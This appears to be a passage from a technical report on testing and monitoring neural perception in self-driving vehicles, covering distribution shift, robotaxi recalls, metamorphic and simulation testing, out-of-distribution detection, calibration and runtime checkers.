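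Vision-language models can appear robust to degraded images because they make little use of the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie et al., 2025) tested 12 such models on about 20,500 questions about driving scenes, using clean images, degraded images or no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image, because they could draw on general knowledge or on hints in the question. For example, if most cars in a dataset drive straight on, a model can answer "straight on" for any car and usually be right. A score that hardly falls in fog may therefore mean that the model can cope with fog, or that it was not using the image much. Removing the image, as this study did, distinguishes the two. Models released since then may rely more on the image.

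*WildIng* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, was about 85 per cent accurate on African camera-trap photographs after further training on others from the same collection. On American photographs, its accuracy fell to about 16 per cent. Few species live in both places, so the scenery and the kinds of animal changed together, and the drop is little evidence of the effect of either alone.

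### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

CLIP is also the best-known evidence that larger and more varied training data can help. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that matched its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

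| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76% | 76% |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 64% | 70% |
| ObjectNet | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 38% | 89% |

CLIP did far better on every unfamiliar set, although it had not been trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions for part of ImageNet and trained models with and without them. The captions made little difference to robustness, and the researchers concluded that the variety of the pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

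Sceptics argue that a sketch is not a new condition for a model trained on millions of sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) sorted a large internet collection into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, then trained CLIP models on only one kind. Without renditions in the training data, much of CLIP's advantage on them disappeared. They describe CLIP's apparent ability to generalise as largely an illusion created by test conditions that also occur in the training data.

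Both sides accept that varied data improves results on varied tests. They disagree about whether the model has learned something that carries over to conditions missing from its data. The experiment with separated data is the better evidence on that question because it controls what the model has seen. An engineer who needs a detector for driving in snow may not care about the distinction, since one that works because it trained on snow is good enough.

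Some conditions remain rare or absent in any data collection. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of vision-language models on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of something adds ten points, the next ten points require going from 1,000 to 10,000. Perhaps nobody has that many pictures of people in smoke next to a burning building. The National Academies also see no guarantee that diverse data will include every way a new object can differ from familiar ones. More varied data leaves fewer conditions that are new to a detector, but the team still has to test the detector in the ones that matter.

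### Moving a lidar threshold into rain

A change in conditions can also make a setting that engineers chose after training unsuitable. In their 2026 lidar study, Patel and Jung combined four car detectors trained with different random seeds. One measure counted a box as uncertain if the four detectors placed it differently, and a second did so if their confidence in it was low. Patel and Jung set a threshold for discarding uncertain boxes in one condition, to keep the average share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones within a limit. They then used the same threshold in other conditions.

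They also calculated how well uncertainty separated wrong boxes from correct ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When they treated each frame as independent, a threshold set to meet a 10 per cent limit no longer met it after any of the three changes listed in the table.

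| Change of condition | Wrong boxes before discarding | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far objects (KITTI) | 34% to 76% | 0.92 to 0.85 |
| Clear weather to rain (nuScenes) | 33% to 42% | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% to 55% | 0.75 to 0.91 |

In rain, uncertainty distinguished correct boxes from wrong ones as well as before, but the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted rose from 9 to 17 per cent. Part of the reason, as with day and night, is that a larger share of all boxes was wrong. For example, if a threshold keeps 80 per cent of correct boxes and 10 per cent of wrong ones, an increase in wrong boxes from 33 to 42 per cent of all boxes raises their share of accepted boxes from 5.8 to 8.3 per cent. The wrong boxes were also spread differently across frames, which raised the average further.

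The threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI for another reason. Patel and Jung had trained a separate set of detectors on each dataset, and the uncertainty values were lower overall on KITTI. The threshold therefore let through about 25 per cent of the wrong boxes there, compared with 8 per cent on nuScenes. The AUROC was higher on KITTI, so an engineer who checked only that measure would have expected an improvement.

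These results are weaker than they look. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, they could not show that any threshold had exceeded its limit. The rain data came from only 24 recordings, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole change.

A threshold that stays within its limit on wrong boxes may still not be useful. At a stricter limit of 1 per cent, the thresholds that still held in new conditions kept at most 29 per cent of the correct boxes. A detector could meet the limit by discarding every box, so Patel and Jung want a second limit on missed objects. A team could set a separate threshold for rain, but the vehicle would then need to detect rain reliably. A single threshold that meets the limit in all conditions avoids this, but it discards more correct boxes in easy conditions.

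### Smoke, closed lanes and flood water

Three robotaxi recalls in 2026 show the effect difficult conditions can have on a complete vehicle. The companies described the recalls in filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into a fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and emergency crews had not yet placed cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox says that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, so perception failed. It is unclear from the filing whether planning failed as well, since planning software cannot respond to smoke that the perception software has not detected. Zoox found no other similar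 event, and it released new software to all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July.

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covers 3,871 vehicles and involves both perception and planning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six vehicles in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones, which is a failure of perception. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the system may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both, but it does not specify which applied to each of the seven events. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives higher priority to staying out of them, and slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one.

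Waymo finished installing this software by 29 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips throughout the US while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in spring, but they show that the June update was not enough to keep the vehicles out of closed lanes. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its low injury rate is not evidence about this problem.

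In the flood case, perception worked at least in part. On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the vehicle away and that nobody was hurt. The failure Waymo describes lies in planning, since the vehicle could respond to the water by slowing without stopping. Perception may have contributed by misjudging the depth, but the filing does not mention this. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its vehicles away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

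None of the three filings describes the training data. Smoke, cones and flood water may have been rare in it, or the model may have learned too little from the examples it had. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much distribution shift contributed to each failure.

The filings do not establish that anyone made a coding error either. The field for the cause is blank in all three. NHTSA's letters to the companies refer to software in their subject lines, as in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) and *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), and both list self-driving software as the component. But a "defect" in a recall is a safety problem in the product, whatever its origin, so it can be a programmer's mistake, a rule that works as written but is dangerous, or learned weights that fail to detect smoke.

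A software update does not reveal the defect's origin either, because companies deliver new weights and new rules in the same way as repaired code. In each filing, the company also put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent, although Zoox reported a single event. Vehicles that run the same software and weights have the same weaknesses, even if some have not met the conditions that expose those weaknesses. To find the cause, an investigator would have to replay the recorded sensor data through the vehicle's software, find the stage where the output first went wrong, and check whether the program at that stage had departed from its specification.

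## How engineers search for failures beyond the test set

Engineers can test how the detector handles smoke or flood water before a vehicle encounters them. They can add smoke to recorded images or build the scene in a simulator. But nobody has labelled these new images, so the team first needs a way to tell whether an output is wrong.

### The oracle problem

The annotators' boxes serve as the test oracle for the held-out test set, but new images have no such boxes. Software engineers call this lack of a known right answer the oracle problem, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes it as a major bottleneck in testing automated driving. People can label new images, but labeling 100,000 at 30 seconds each takes more than 800 hours.

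Many test generators start from a labelled image, change it slightly and assume that the old label still holds. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked that assumption for five generators with the help of 220 people. Automatic checks accepted 84 per cent of the generated images as valid, but the original label no longer fit some of them.

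### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two outputs instead of the correctness of one. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but knows that sin(−1.3) must equal −sin(1.3). If the program's two answers break this relation, at least one is wrong.

Similarly, if an engineer mirrors an image, a detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a video played backwards, in which a recognition system should detect the same objects as in the original.

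Fog makes a more useful test. Suppose the detector finds a man standing 20 metres away, directly in front of a wall. Software can add fog with the formula

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is a pixel's original value, A is the brightness of the fog, β is the fog's density, and d is the distance, which the lidar can measure, to whatever the pixel shows. The relation holds if the detector still draws a box in roughly the same place.

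The man's coat might differ from the wall by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.03 (a visibility of about 100 metres), t is 0.55 and the difference shrinks to 0.165, or 42 of the 256 brightness levels. If the detector misses the man here, the engineers have probably found a weakness. With β = 0.15 (a visibility of about 20 metres), t is 0.05 and the difference shrinks to about four levels. Camera noise can hide a difference that small, so the image may no longer contain enough evidence of a person, but the test still counts the missing box as a failure.

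Riccio and Tonella define a test image as valid only if a person can confidently label it, which rules out the thickest fog. Experiments on human eyesight like those described earlier can set the limit for β. The vehicle could still hit the man in thicker fog, but a relation for that case has to cover the whole vehicle, which should slow down when it can't detect objects far enough ahead.

The relation also needs some tolerance. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes tests that insert an object into a scene and check for the old detections plus one new one. Requiring the old detections to match exactly causes many false alarms, because their bounding boxes shift slightly.

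### From DeepTest to AutoMT

In 2017, researchers began applying this idea to driving networks on a large scale. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) altered camera images in nine ways, including fog, rain, blur and rotation, and checked whether three networks still steered much as before. They reported thousands of erroneous behaviours.

DeepRoad criticized DeepTest's fog for looking like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain for looking like lines drawn across the picture. When a network steers differently in such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. DeepRoad instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It learned from YouTube videos to turn sunny highway scenes into snowy or rainy ones. The three steering networks tested on these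 images again behaved inconsistently in thousands of cases.

DeepRoad counted a failure for every frame in which the steering angle changed by more than a chosen bound. Neighbouring frames from the same drive are likely to fail together, so counts in the thousands do not mean thousands of separate weaknesses.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. Language models turned German and Californian traffic rules into relations, such as "if a red light appears at an intersection, the vehicle should slow down". Image-editing software then added the red light to a recorded scene, and a video model continued the scene for several frames. Six research networks that predict speed and steering, none of them products on the road, broke the relations in 9 to 28 per cent of tests.

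Only 41 per cent of the generated German tests and 48 per cent of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks. Most of the rest failed because the editing software had not made the requested change. Fifteen licensed drivers then judged 118 of the valid pairs.

| | Drivers judged the motion unreasonable | Drivers judged it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
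| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

By the drivers' judgement, about a third of the reported violations were false alarms, and the relations missed about two fifths of the real problems. In one false alarm, the software added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers considered safe. In one missed problem, the network slowed down for a red light, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers agreed with one another only moderately, so their judgement is an imperfect oracle too.

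A metamorphic relation can also hold because both outputs are wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025) used 835 film frames to test software that locates people's joints. They checked its output against both human labels and metamorphic relations, and each method found failures that the other missed. Every frame showed a person, but if the software found nobody in either the original or the altered frame, it broke no relation.

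### Why covering the code says little

In ordinary software, testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A line that the tests never run may contain a bug they could not have exposed.

High code coverage does not show that a neural network has been tested thoroughly. The program multiplies the input by weights, adds up the results and repeats this layer by layer, whatever the image shows. Processing one photograph of an empty street therefore runs nearly every line of code, and processing a photograph of a crowd runs the same lines with different numbers. Code coverage is still useful for the software around the network, such as the part that discards bounding boxes with low confidence.

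Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is one of the network's units, and it counts as covered once at least one test image raises its output above a threshold:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / total number of neurons.

Their procedure for finding failures uses several networks trained for the same task:

1. Choose an image that all the networks classify alike, for example as "pedestrian".
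2. Pick one of the networks, and a neuron that no test has yet covered.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects a combined score. The score rises when the chosen network becomes less confident in "pedestrian", when the other networks become more confident, and when the uncovered neuron's output grows.
4. Change the pixels slightly to raise the score, allowing only certain changes, such as different lighting or a small patch that covers part of the scene.
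5. Repeat until the chosen network disagrees with the others.

This search resembles training, except that the program adjusts the image instead of the weights. It needs no label, because when the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But like differential testing of code, it cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

### The evidence against neuron coverage

Tian and colleagues found that changes in neuron coverage correlated with changes in steering, and that combining their image alterations doubled coverage on average. But a network should steer differently when the road bends, so a change in steering is not evidence of an error.

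High coverage can also be trivial to achieve. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain verification, the input (0.6, 0.4) gives both units a positive output. With a threshold of zero, that single test achieves 100 per cent coverage, even though no other input has been tested.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the usefulness of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To raise coverage, they took standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained images that looked less natural and produced outputs that favoured some classes over others. A team that aims for higher coverage could therefore end up with a worse test set.

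### Measures that do better

Surprise adequacy, from Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), measures how unfamiliar an image is to the network. One version compares the outputs of the network's neurons for a new image with those for the training images. The surprise is a/b, where a is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. A value of 0.2 means that the new image is close to a familiar example, and a value of 1.5 means that it is further from that example than the example is from another class.

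Another approach ignores the network under test and measures how much the test images differ from one another. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, used a separate network to convert each image into a list of features. If the rows of a matrix V are these lists, the geometric diversity of the test set is

det(V·Vᵀ).

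For two lists of length 1 at an angle θ, this equals sin²θ, which is 0 for identical images and 1 for images with nothing in common. The researchers grouped similar mispredictions and treated each group as one fault, to avoid counting the same weakness many times. Test sets with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults. The coverage measures they tried, which depend on the network's internal activity, were much worse indicators of how many faults a test set would reveal.

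Very simple measures work well for choosing which new images to label first. Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 32,200 models for *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*. Ranking inputs by the model's uncertainty brought more of its errors to the top than ranking by neuron coverage or surprise coverage.

Feature diversity thus has the best support as a measure of a whole test set, and low confidence has the best support as a way to select individual images. But both studies used classifiers, which always return a class and a confidence. A detector that fails to detect a person may return no box for them, even at low confidence, so ranking images by confidence can miss the worst errors.

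### Mutating a model to judge its tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects small deliberate faults, like those that researchers put into training code in the experiments described earlier. A test "kills" a faulty copy of the program, or mutant, if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding mutants that always behave like the original.

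Mutation testing measures the quality of a network's test data by altering the network and checking whether the tests detect the change. In 2018, the tool MuNN deleted neurons or changed weights in a trained network, and DeepMutation could also corrupt the training data or remove a layer before training. If an engineer deletes a neuron that a detector needs to recognise people in wheelchairs, and every test image still gives the right result, the test set probably has too few wheelchair users.

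In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) doubt that most of these changes count as mutation testing. They compare training to a programmer revising a program until it passes a set of tests, where the training examples are the tests and the trained model is the program. Corrupting a training label therefore changes a test rather than the program's logic. By this comparison, only changes to a trained model clearly count as mutation testing.

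Even those mutations may be unrealistic. Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble their real mistakes. But training never duplicates a layer, and nobody can say how close a trained model is to the correct one. Panichella and Liem also point out that the most harmful mistakes in data, such as biased collection, do not show up in any single example. A high mutation score is therefore evidence that the tests detect changes in the network, but weak evidence that they would expose the errors that matter on the road.

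### Scenario testing in simulation

A simulator largely removes the oracle problem, because engineers can calculate the correct bounding box from where the program placed the pedestrian. It also lets them test the whole vehicle in situations too dangerous to stage.

Engineers describe a scenario by its parameters. For a child who runs out from behind a parked van, these might be the vehicle's speed, the child's speed, the moment the child starts running, the van's position, the height of the sun and the colour of the child's coat. With ten values for each, there are a million combinations. At one minute per run, a single computer would need almost two years to try them all.

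A search algorithm uses this time more selectively. It runs some random combinations and records the smallest distance between vehicle and child in each. It then varies the combinations with the smallest distances, keeps the variants that bring the vehicle even closer to the child, and repeats this until the vehicle hits the child or the time runs out.

The worst case is often useless because no detector could prevent it. If the child appears five metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, a collision is unavoidable, since the vehicle needs 21 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier. Engineers therefore limit the parameters to plausible values, or search for the most probable failure instead of the most extreme. They also want failures of different kinds. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes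 a generative model trained to produce possible failures from any starting arrangement of traffic at a simulated four-way intersection. The paper reports that the failures were realistic and varied, and that the method used no knowledge of how the driving system worked.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs. Engineers can estimate the rate by drawing random scenes with realistic frequencies, but rare failures require an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous scenes more common in the simulation and then correcting for it:

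P(failure) = E_q[F(x)·p(x)/q(x)].

F(x) is 1 if the system fails in scene x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the scene's probability on the road, and q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose one scene in 10,000 has strong glare, and the system fails in 10 per cent of those scenes and in no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If engineers include glare in half of 1,000 simulated scenes, they can expect about 50 failures. They weight each failure by the real frequency of glare divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Sampling scenes at their real frequencies would take about five million runs to give an equally precise estimate.

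The method can be badly wrong if the engineers have overlooked another cause of failure. Suppose the system also fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary scenes. The true failure rate is then 11 times the estimate, but the 500 ordinary scenes in the simulation have a 95 per cent chance of containing no such failure. In that case the estimate would stay near 1 in 100,000 and look precise. The estimate also depends on the figure of one glare scene in 10,000, which has to come from real recordings.

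### How far simulated images differ from real ones

Failures in a simulator matter only if the detector would behave similarly with a real camera, but real recordings of bad weather are too scarce to replace simulated ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one test set of real fog, Foggy Driving, has just 101 images.

The most direct way to measure the gap is to compare a detector's results on matched real and artificial images. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) applies this to pedestrians in low light. The researchers paired pedestrians photographed in better light with others photographed in the dark, then darkened the first group's images to the same light level. When they also simulated the camera's noise, the detector's results on the real and artificial dark images were statistically indistinguishable. On a stricter measure, which requires the predicted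 box to match the label very closely, the results differed whatever method they used. Flaws in the artificial images may explain this difference, but annotators may also have drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark images.

Asking people whether an image looks real is a weaker test, because networks can respond to patterns that people don't see. Editing an image can even make a test too easy. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that one detector found generated objects surprisingly easily when they were inserted into street scenes. Additional tests checked whether the detector was responding to the edges of the edited area instead of the objects.

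In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a conventional simulator for the vehicle's motion and generative models to change the scenery, for example from a sunny road to a forest or a dust storm. An automatic check discarded images in which the shape of the road had changed. In 108 simulations, four lane-keeping systems left the road or hit something 600 times. The number of these failures depended heavily on how the researchers changed the images.

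| Method | Images the check discarded | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the whole image from a written instruction | about 48% | 411 |
| Keep the road and repaint the rest | under 1% | 97 |
| Repaint, then refine the whole image | 12% | 92 |

People rated the images from the first method as the least realistic, and those images caused more than two thirds of the failures. Some of these failures may be real weaknesses in unfamiliar scenery, and others may be responses to images that no camera would produce. The automatic check also makes mistakes. Of 51 accepted images on which human judges agreed, three showed a different road from the original.

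### Generated video and learned world models

A learned world model replaces the simulator itself with a network trained on video. The network predicts how a scene will continue, often taking the vehicle's own movements into account. It can produce realistic traffic without anyone modeling every street by hand.

Baresi and colleagues consider such models a poor choice for testing whole vehicles, because they contain no explicit physics and their training data lack events such as collisions. A generated video may therefore show a crash that would not happen in reality, or omit one that would.

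The images are still a problem in more recent work, too. AutoMT used a world model called Vista to turn edited images into video. The drivers rated 64.5 per cent of the videos as realistic, but described one as blurry and unnaturally smooth. Liang and colleagues attribute this to Vista's limited ability to predict how objects move, especially objects that another program has just inserted.

*Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?* (2025) reports that a standard pedestrian tracker frequently missed people in generated videos. This is probably because the videos differ from the real footage used to train the tracker, and because the tracker sometimes misses people even in real videos. The tracker found people more easily in videos from better models. If a detector misses someone in a generated video, an engineer has to find a similar real scene, or stage one safely, before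 concluding that the detector has a weakness on the road.

### What to do with a failure

After confirming a failure, engineers look for its cause. If the training data contain few similar scenes, they collect more and retrain the model. Baresi and colleagues continued training their lane-keeping systems on a mixture of original and generated images. In the simulator's own light and weather conditions, this reduced failures by 35 per cent on average, and by up to 82 per cent in fog. The tests took place in simulation, so they do not show how much the systems would improve on a real road.

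Retraining can cause new errors because it can change every weight in the model, whereas repairing one line of code usually leaves the rest of the program as it was. Suppose the old detector missed 300 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 250. The new one may have found 200 people whom the old one missed, and missed 150 whom the old one found. If most of those 150 are children, the lower total can hide a serious decline in detecting children. Engineers call this a regression. To catch it, they compare the two versions person by person, check each slice of the data separately, and repeat the tests that exposed earlier failures.

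Engineers also need fresh data to test a repair, because success on the scenes used for retraining is weak evidence that the model will handle others. A team can retrain on some examples of a failure and hold back others, from different recordings, to test whether the repair extends to similar scenes. To estimate the new error rate, the team needs a random sample of recordings not used in the search or the retraining.

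### Why a search that finds nothing proves little

The results of a search do not show how often a network would fail on the road, because the search chooses each scene based on what happened in earlier ones. If a search tries 30,000 scenes and finds no missed pedestrian, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but that rule requires independent scenes drawn at random from the conditions on the road. The search may have spent all 30,000 runs on variations of the same crossing. Similarly, the violations in 9 to 28 per cent of AutoMT's tests do not mean that those networks would fail that often in traffic.

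If the engineers instead draw the 30,000 scenes at random from the simulator, the bound is valid only for scenes from the simulator. If the simulator's library has no wheelchair users, the detector could miss every wheelchair user on the road, and more simulated runs would not reveal the problem.

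## Catching and containing errors in operation

A vehicle on the road has no human labels to check its detector's output against. If the detector misses someone, the vehicle's software has to rely on indirect signs that something may be wrong, and then act to limit the harm.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data. It scores how unfamiliar each frame is and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. A simple score for a classifier is 1 minus its highest class probability. Other scores, such as surprise adequacy, measure how far the image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Another method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary street images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

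After an alarm, the vehicle behaves more cautiously. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle with an unidentified object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let the camera recognise it. They also suggest that the vehicle should keep well away from a new kind of object that looks able to move. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance. With the braking and response time assumed earlier, a vehicle needs 21 metres to stop from 14 m/s and about 12 metres from 10 m/s.

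Unfamiliar frames are rare, so most alarms are false even with a good detector. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

At ten frames per second, a 5 per cent false alarm rate would give the vehicle one false alarm every two seconds on average. The rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be right.

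Engineers can require alarms in five consecutive frames before the vehicle reacts. If false alarms were independent, only about 1 in 3 million five-frame runs would trigger a reaction by mistake. But dirt on the lens can cause alarms in hundreds of consecutive frames, and a vehicle moving at 14 m/s travels 7 metres during a half-second wait. Engineers can also match the reaction to how reliable the alarm is. If 98 per cent of a detector's alarms are false, it should not trigger emergency braking, but it may be good enough to choose which recordings to keep.

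### How well these detectors work

Current detectors are much worse than the one in this example when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. The standard measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95 per cent of the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a method based on a vision-language model:

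| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 60.9% | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | 0.92 |

On the first test, the method catches only 39 per cent of the unfamiliar images. If 1 frame in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

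Researchers call these "near" tests because both sets contain everyday objects. In "far" tests, the unfamiliar images look very different. *AOE* (2026), for example, tests models for CIFAR photographs on handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. Doing well on one kind of test does not guarantee doing well on the other. In *RankOOD* (2025), the G-ODIN method came first in one comparison on CIFAR-100 but performed worst on the near tests for every dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports that the performance of several existing methods depends strongly on the dataset.

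All these tests use photographs of single subjects. A street scene with one strange object is mostly familiar, so a score for the whole frame may hardly change.

### Differences a network does not represent

According to the National Academies, better scores may not be enough, because a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that help with its task. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar object, and no score based on that representation can distinguish the two.

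The two-unit network from the section on verification illustrates this. Its units have the values h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.3 for both the input (0.2, 0.6) and the input (0.3, 0.5). If only the first input occurred in training, a score calculated from h₁ and h₂ would be the same for both, so no threshold could flag only the second as unfamiliar. A score calculated from the inputs would show the difference, but the pixels in a real image also change for unimportant reasons, such as a moving cloud.

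More varied training data reduces this problem but does not remove it. An out-of-distribution detector is also hard to test, because once engineers have collected images of a new object, they usually want to train the perception model on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can hold some objects back for testing, but the measured error rate applies to future objects only if these resemble the ones held back. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this resemblance before deployment.

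A separate detector can check whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain. It can use satellite positioning to recognise the type of road and a camera to recognise fog or darkness. Engineers can list in advance many of the ways a vehicle could leave the domain, which makes this detector easier to evaluate. But if it uses a learned model to recognise fog, it will sometimes be wrong too.

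### Calibrated confidence

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 should contain a pedestrian.

The planning software needs calibrated probabilities to weigh one risk against another. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a person in its path exceeds about 1 per cent. If the detector reported 0.5 per cent when the true probability was 5 per cent, the vehicle would drive on when it should brake.

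Neural networks are often too confident, and engineers can correct this after training by dividing the network's score z by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

A score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. The team chooses the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out images. According to the National Academies, this takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely match conditions on the road.

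A detector can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated under some conditions. Of the 1,000 boxes, 950 might come from daytime images, with 893 correct, and 50 from night images, with 7 correct. The total is 900 correct, which matches the confidence of 0.9. If the vehicle then drives more at night and half the boxes come from night images, only 54 per cent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 will be correct. Calibration also does not help when the detector draws no box around a person.

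### Comparing frames and sensors

The vehicle can also check outputs against each other as it drives. If the detector finds a person in ten frames in a row, it should find them in the eleventh unless they have left the camera's view or gone behind something. If it doesn't, tracking software can keep the person on its list for a short time and make the vehicle slow down. Tracking does not help with a person the detector has never found.

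Other sensors offer a more independent comparison. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the objects several perception models report. It compares only objects in a zone around the vehicle that grows with speed, braking distance and steering angle, because including every distant object would cause many needless alarms. If the models' outputs differ there by more than a set tolerance, the system can exclude the outlier or stop the vehicle.

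In a car park test of the monitor, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two models there is no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which model was right.

In a second test, a man lay on the ground in front of the vehicle. An out-of-distribution detector flagged the scene because the training data contained nobody in this posture, and the vehicle stopped. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the model on the recording, it recognised the man as a pedestrian and the detector raised no alarm. However, they tested only staged scenes and reported no rates of missed or false alarms. They also tested the retrained model on nearly the same scene, which gives little evidence that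 it would recognise people lying elsewhere.

### Simple checkers

Engineers can limit a learned component without predicting when it will fail. In the doer-checker pattern, one component acts and a simpler one can overrule it. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train whose speed a learned model controls. If a gyro sensor shows that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve, the checker applies the brakes without needing to calculate the right speed.

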